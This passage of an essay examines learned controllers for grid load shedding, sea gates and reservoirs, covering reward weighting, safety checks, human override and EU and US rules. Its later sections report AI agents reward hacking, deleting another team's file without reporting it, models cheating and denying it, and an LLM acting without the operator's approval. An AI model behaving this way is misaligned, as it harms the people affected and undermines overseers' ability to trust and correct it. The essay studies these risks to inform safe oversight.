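A useless command is an order to shed load at a substation that has none left. A voltage shortfall of 10 per cent at one point carried a penalty of 26 for each tenth of a second, the same as shedding about 0.17 units of load on the model's scale. If any voltage was still below 95 per cent of normal four seconds after the fault ended, the penalty was 1,000 instead.

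The designers estimated a plausible range for these weights, trained the controller with several combinations, and kept the one that performed best. That is a sensible way to make training work, but it gives no reason to think the weights strike the right balance between the grid and the people who lose power.

Training took 1.2 million decisions and 21 hours on one workstation. The simulator applied short circuits at three places on a standard test network with 39 connection points, called buses. Simulation helps because it can produce thousands of emergencies that a real grid might never experience.

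The researchers then tested the controller on 960 new scenarios, of which 462 required load shedding. It scored better than the relays in 92 per cent of those 462. They also compared it with a program that used a mathematical model of the grid to calculate the best action. The learned controller did better than the program in only 57 per cent of cases when the model was accurate, but in 91 per cent when the model's description of the air conditioners was off by 10 per cent.

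All these comparisons used the reward the designers had written. In the other 36 cases, the relays did at least as well. An average score is also a poor measure of how bad a controller's failures are.

A high success rate can also be only slightly better than that of a simple rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) tested a learned controller that adjusted power stations to stop failures from spreading. The controller succeeded in 97.8 per cent of 1,000 trials on a 118-bus network, but running every generator at half power succeeded in 97.0 per cent. The gap was wider on a smaller network, where the controller succeeded in 95.5 per cent of trials and the half-power rule in 85.6 per cent.

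### Checking an action before it happens

More recent controllers often have a separate safety check. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) used a quick simulation to test each proposed action. If the action would overload a line, the check replaced it with a safe alternative that changed as little as possible. The learned part did not need any information about the safety limits.

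On a 14-bus network with no forced failures, the learned controller alone kept the grid running for an average of 164 of 200 rounds. Adding the check raised this to 188. When Malik disconnected a line, the controller alone failed within 50 rounds on average. A version that combined the check with separate layers for planning and carrying out actions lasted all 200.

Some of the checked runs still ended early, as the average of 188 shows, although Malik describes safety as independent of how good the learned part is. The check covers only a short way ahead, so a series of individually safe actions may leave no safe action available. It tests for overloaded lines and for parts of the grid breaking away, so it might not have detected the high voltage that brought down the Iberian grid.

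### How the weights choose who loses power

The reward used by Huang and colleagues applies the same penalty per unit of load shed at each of the three substations, so the controller sheds load wherever doing so helps the voltage most, regardless of who lives there.

Suppose a controller can fix a problem by shedding 10 MW in district A or 8 MW in district B. If it weights both districts equally, it chooses B. If each megawatt in B counts 1.2 times as much, the weighted loss there is 9.6, and the controller still chooses B. At 1.3 the weighted loss is 10.4, so it cuts power to A instead. An engineer might make a change this small to improve training.

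*Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) makes such priorities explicit by giving each load a criticality value between 0 and 1. Hospitals rank above homes and shops, and the controller sheds loads with low values first. The values can change as an outage continues, so a hospital with a day's generator fuel might start with a moderate value that rises as the fuel runs out.

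Weights also determine how much load a controller sheds in total. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026) found that raising the penalty for load shedding reduced unserved demand. But the learned controllers stored more energy for outages that might never happen, which raised operating costs. Whoever sets the penalty therefore also decides how much customers should pay to avoid blackouts. In Britain, Ofgem makes that choice when it approves the level of reserves.

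### Learned control of gates and dams

People have more time to decide at a sea gate than on a failing grid, but the gate's controller faces a similar conflict between interests. At Hvide Sande on the Danish west coast, 14 gates separate the North Sea from Ringkøbing Fjord, and human operators decide when to open them. High water damages homes around the fjord, while low water dries out nesting sites. Boats need the gates closed to reach a nearby lock without fighting the current, but fish need at least one gate open.

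Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control*, trained a controller on a simulation of the fjord. Every ten minutes it could open no gates, one gate or all 14. Some limits were absolute. For example, the gates had to stay closed when the water levels on the two sides differed by more than a metre. Everything else was a matter of weights:

| Outcome | Penalty |
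|---|---|
| Each minute outside the safe water level | 1,000,000 |
| Each change of the gates | 20 |
| Each minute that fish could have passed but the gates were closed | 1 |
| Boats waiting | 0.1 × the square of the waiting time |

With these weights, one minute outside the safe water level counts as much as nearly two years of blocked fish. When the researchers reduced the weight on water level, some controllers let the water leave the safe range, in the worst case for about 0.55 per cent of the time. Higher weights led to longer waits for boats, occasionally more than 40 minutes. Kristjansen and colleagues call the choice of weights "a political matter" because it depends on what the gates' owner considers a good balance.

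They compared the controller with a fixed rule based on the operators' guidelines, using three-day periods from 2018:

| Sea conditions | Time at a safe level, fixed rule | Time at a safe level, learned | Gate changes, fixed rule | Gate changes, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63% | 100% | 26 | 40 |
| Low | 82% | 100% | 36 | 37 |
| High | 77% | 100% | 26 | 32 |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the fixed rule never missed the safe range by more than 2 cm. The rule also ignored the weather forecast, which the learned controller used. In training, the simulated sea level differed from the recorded level by at most half a centimetre, whereas real forecasts for Hoek van Holland were typically off by about 12 cm.

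The model also treats the fjord's surface as flat, but strong wind can make the water 70 cm higher at one end than at the other, nearly three times the width of the safe range. Residents at one end could be flooded while the controller recorded a safe average water level.

An operator controlling several reservoirs may have to choose which valley to flood. Fu, Lin and Xiong (2025), in *MARLIN*, trained a separate controller for each reservoir in a network and gave each reservoir a flood weight, so that populated areas could have priority. In a simulation with drought in the east and flood risk in the west, their system met 94.3 per cent of water demand in the east and prevented 97.1 per cent of flooding in the west, compared with 67.8 and 71.2 per cent for a baseline.

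The flood term adds a fixed penalty for each reservoir above its safe level, no matter how far above it is. Suppose three reservoirs have equal weights. If all three rise 5 cm too high, the penalty is 3. If one rises a metre too high and the others stay just below their limits, the penalty is 1. On this term alone, the controller would concentrate the flood in one place. That might be the right choice if the land there is empty, but the designers may not have realized they were making it when they chose the formula.

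MARLIN also comes closest to letting AI set priorities. A language model reads weather forecasts, official notices and social media, and adjusts three weights that determine how the reservoirs coordinate. Before a storm, for example, it reduces the weight on releasing water in step with neighbouring reservoirs and increases the weight on acting differently from them. It selects only from templates that people wrote, but a false report on social media could still change how much water reaches a town. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that few water managers have evaluated the system.

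*Gym4ReaL* (2025) found that a learned controller avoided overflow at a single dam much better than expert rules did. The controller's reward was based on daily water demand and the reservoir's capacity, so the result does not show how such a controller would divide flood losses between towns.

### Language models as advisers

A language model can misread a question, invent a number or propose an action nobody wanted. One way to manage these risks is to let the model request calculations but not perform them. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an assistant restricted in this way on a simulation of the Greek transmission grid that uses real measurements.

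The operator asks a question in ordinary language. The model chooses from an approved list of tools, such as a program that calculates power flows, and conventional software runs the calculation. A separate layer of software enforces four rules:

- Only approved tools can run.
- The model can take only a limited number of steps.
- Any action with an effect outside the assistant needs the operator's approval.
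- Every number the operator sees comes from the calculation.

The main model completed 93.7 per cent of 590 test runs successfully. All four rules held in 1,416 runs with four models, including runs with deliberately misleading requests and data. Without the layer, the main model went ahead without asking in all 45 runs that needed approval, and the calculations supported the numbers in only 39.2 per cent of its answers.

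The safety of this design came from the layer around the model. But the rules cannot ensure that the advice is correct, and about one task in 16 still failed. An operator in a hurry might approve a bad suggestion because its numbers came from a trustworthy program, even though the program had solved the wrong problem.

Other researchers want the model to propose the action. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026), a language model writes its plan in a restricted format that existing grid software can check before anyone carries it out.

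### Agents that reach a goal by the wrong means

A controller can follow its instructions and still do something its designers would never have approved. When an AI system satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended job, researchers call it reward hacking. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents built on leading models do this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The worst result was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

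Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A load-shedding agent could similarly meet its megawatt target by cutting power to a gas plant that supplies a power station.

These percentages do not estimate how often AI would fail in a control room. The tests involve ordinary tasks for general-purpose agents, whereas a learned load-shedding controller has a handful of possible actions. A controller can also fail without cheating, because of a bad forecast or a broken sensor. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a score of 0.8 per cent could mean that an agent cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others. If that scenario were common in a control room, the average would greatly understate how often the agent would cheat there.

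The results do show that the choice of model matters a great deal, and that giving an agent a goal does not ensure it will use acceptable means. Using several agents may make the problem worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated after seeing it. Companies whose agents shared a log during a blackout would therefore need to keep rejected shortcuts out of the log.

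### Conditions for letting AI choose

The failures of older rules suggest what a utility or dam owner should have to show before AI chooses who loses power or gets flooded.

An accountable body would first have to approve the priorities, in words and as the numbers in the AI's reward function. At Wivenhoe Dam, the manual's flowchart contradicted the manual's definition of a strategy, and a reward function can contradict a written policy just as easily. Approving the numbers alone would not be enough, because few people can tell what decisions they would lead to. De Carvalho and colleagues found that even with standard fairness formulas, it is unclear which value to choose for the main setting and how much changing it would alter the result. The developer could show the body who would lose in each of a set of sample emergencies.

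The controller should also have a limited set of actions. A high penalty for cutting off a hospital only discourages that choice, and the controller may still make it if the penalties for the alternatives add up to more. If the hospital's breaker is not among the available actions, the controller cannot open it. A controller in Texas would also need a firm limit on how much of the load reserved for frequency relays it could use.

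Regulators would need evidence of how often the controller fails. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Demonstrating a rate of one in 10,000, the limit for BOS failing to close the barrier, would therefore take about 30,000 successful tests. Malik's 20 trials with a disconnected line are compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in seven. The 1,416 runs by Mylonas and colleagues suggest a rate below about one in 500, but this evidence is weaker because the runs repeated the same 118 tasks. Simulated tests also cannot reveal mistakes in the simulator.

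The system must recognize conditions it was not designed for. The frequency relays in Spain and Portugal could not do this when the main problem was voltage. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) describes a frequency controller with a conventional one as a fallback. In tests on a 140-bus model, the safety system intervened about 1 per cent of the time when demand was normal or high, but much more often when demand was 10 to 20 per cent below normal.

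The training data covered demand from 15 per cent below normal to 15 per cent above. Some of the trouble therefore occurred inside that range, while demand 20 per cent above normal caused little. A check that only compared conditions with the training data would have missed some of the trouble, so the safety system also has to monitor the controller's actions.

Good data on protected loads may be harder to obtain than a good controller. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) found that correcting noisy estimates of demand kept a simulated grid running substantially longer under the same control rule. But that kind of correction would not have identified the Texas gas facilities whose owners had never applied for protection. A controller would have treated them as ordinary load and might have cut their power, as people did.

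People who lose power or get flooded need records that let them challenge the decision. Those records cannot depend on the AI's own account, so they should come from the breakers, the sensors and the software around the model. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber-security tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

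Good records could make a learned controller's decisions easier to examine than a human's. If the operator keeps the inputs and the exact software version, an investigator can rerun the emergency with a different weight and see who would have lost power. Nobody could do that with the engineers at Wivenhoe, whose accounts of their own decisions were inconsistent.

Finally, a public body has to renew its approval when the controller changes. This is difficult at Hvide Sande, where the design calls for training a new controller with each new forecast, about every six hours. The body could not hold hearings that often, but it could approve the weights, the absolute limits and an automatic test that every new version must pass, and require a fresh decision if any of those changed. The test would matter because controllers trained with identical weights still behaved differently.

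### Whether an override means anything

A person cannot supervise a controller that acts every tenth of a second. In the voltage example, the controller could shed load at all three substations before an operator had read the alarm. Critics can fairly object that such a system has a human override mainly so that somebody can be blamed.

A defender can reply that relays have worked this way for decades. People control them by choosing the settings, approving the programme and reviewing what happened. On this view, people exercise meaningful control over a fast system by designing and approving it, and a stop button would add little.

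The reply is right about where control has to lie, but learned controllers are harder to approve than relays. An engineer can read a relay's setting and predict what it will do at 48.7 Hz. The network that Huang and colleagues trained contains about 96,000 adjustable numbers, and a regulator would learn almost nothing from reading them. The regulator would have to base approval on tests and on limits that a simpler device enforces.

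Some forms of override still work. Staff can switch to ordinary relays before a storm if they distrust the controller, and they can reconnect customers afterwards. They should not be able to stop load shedding halfway without a replacement, because the grid might then collapse. Reconnecting customers too early is also risky, as it was in Britain in 2019, so an override needs its own rules.

People usually have enough time to intervene at dams and sea gates. But, as at the Maeslant Barrier, staff may not get enough practice to know when to disagree with the controller. They would need a forecast from another source and regular exercises in which the controller is set up to make errors.

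### European law and American guidance

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned controller that shed load to prevent a blackout would probably count as high-risk. A frequency relay would not, because the Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. Mylonas and colleagues designed their approval rule partly to meet the Act's requirement for human oversight.

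The list does not mention flood barriers. A dam that supplies drinking water or electricity might qualify, but a gate that only keeps out the sea does not clearly fit any listed category. Unless another part of the Act applied, a learned controller at Hvide Sande that could flood homes might not be classed as high-risk, even though a safety component at a waterworks would be.

The Act also gives people affected by infrastructure decisions fewer protections than it gives others. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, such as an AI-assisted refusal of a welfare benefit. Both articles exempt critical infrastructure, so a family cut off by a load-shedding system has no right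 under the Act to ask what part AI played.

These exemptions are broader than security requires. A utility could explain why a neighbourhood lost power without publishing a map of the grid's weak points, and a fundamental rights assessment does not have to be published in full.

Companies that supply AI systems for critical infrastructure normally check compliance themselves. A substantial change requires a new assessment, unless the supplier specified the change in the original one. This exemption would suit a controller that retrains every six hours, provided someone had carefully examined the retraining procedure in the original assessment. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

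American guidance on AI in infrastructure is mostly voluntary. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia and several other countries published principles for using AI in systems that control physical equipment. The agencies recommend human oversight and a safe way to fail, and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. This advice would allow an assistant like the Greek one, as long as an operator made the decision.

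Binding reliability rules apply whatever technology a utility uses. If a machine-learning controller replaced the relays in an underfrequency load-shedding programme, the planner would still have to test the programme under PRC-006, which does not specify which customers lose power.
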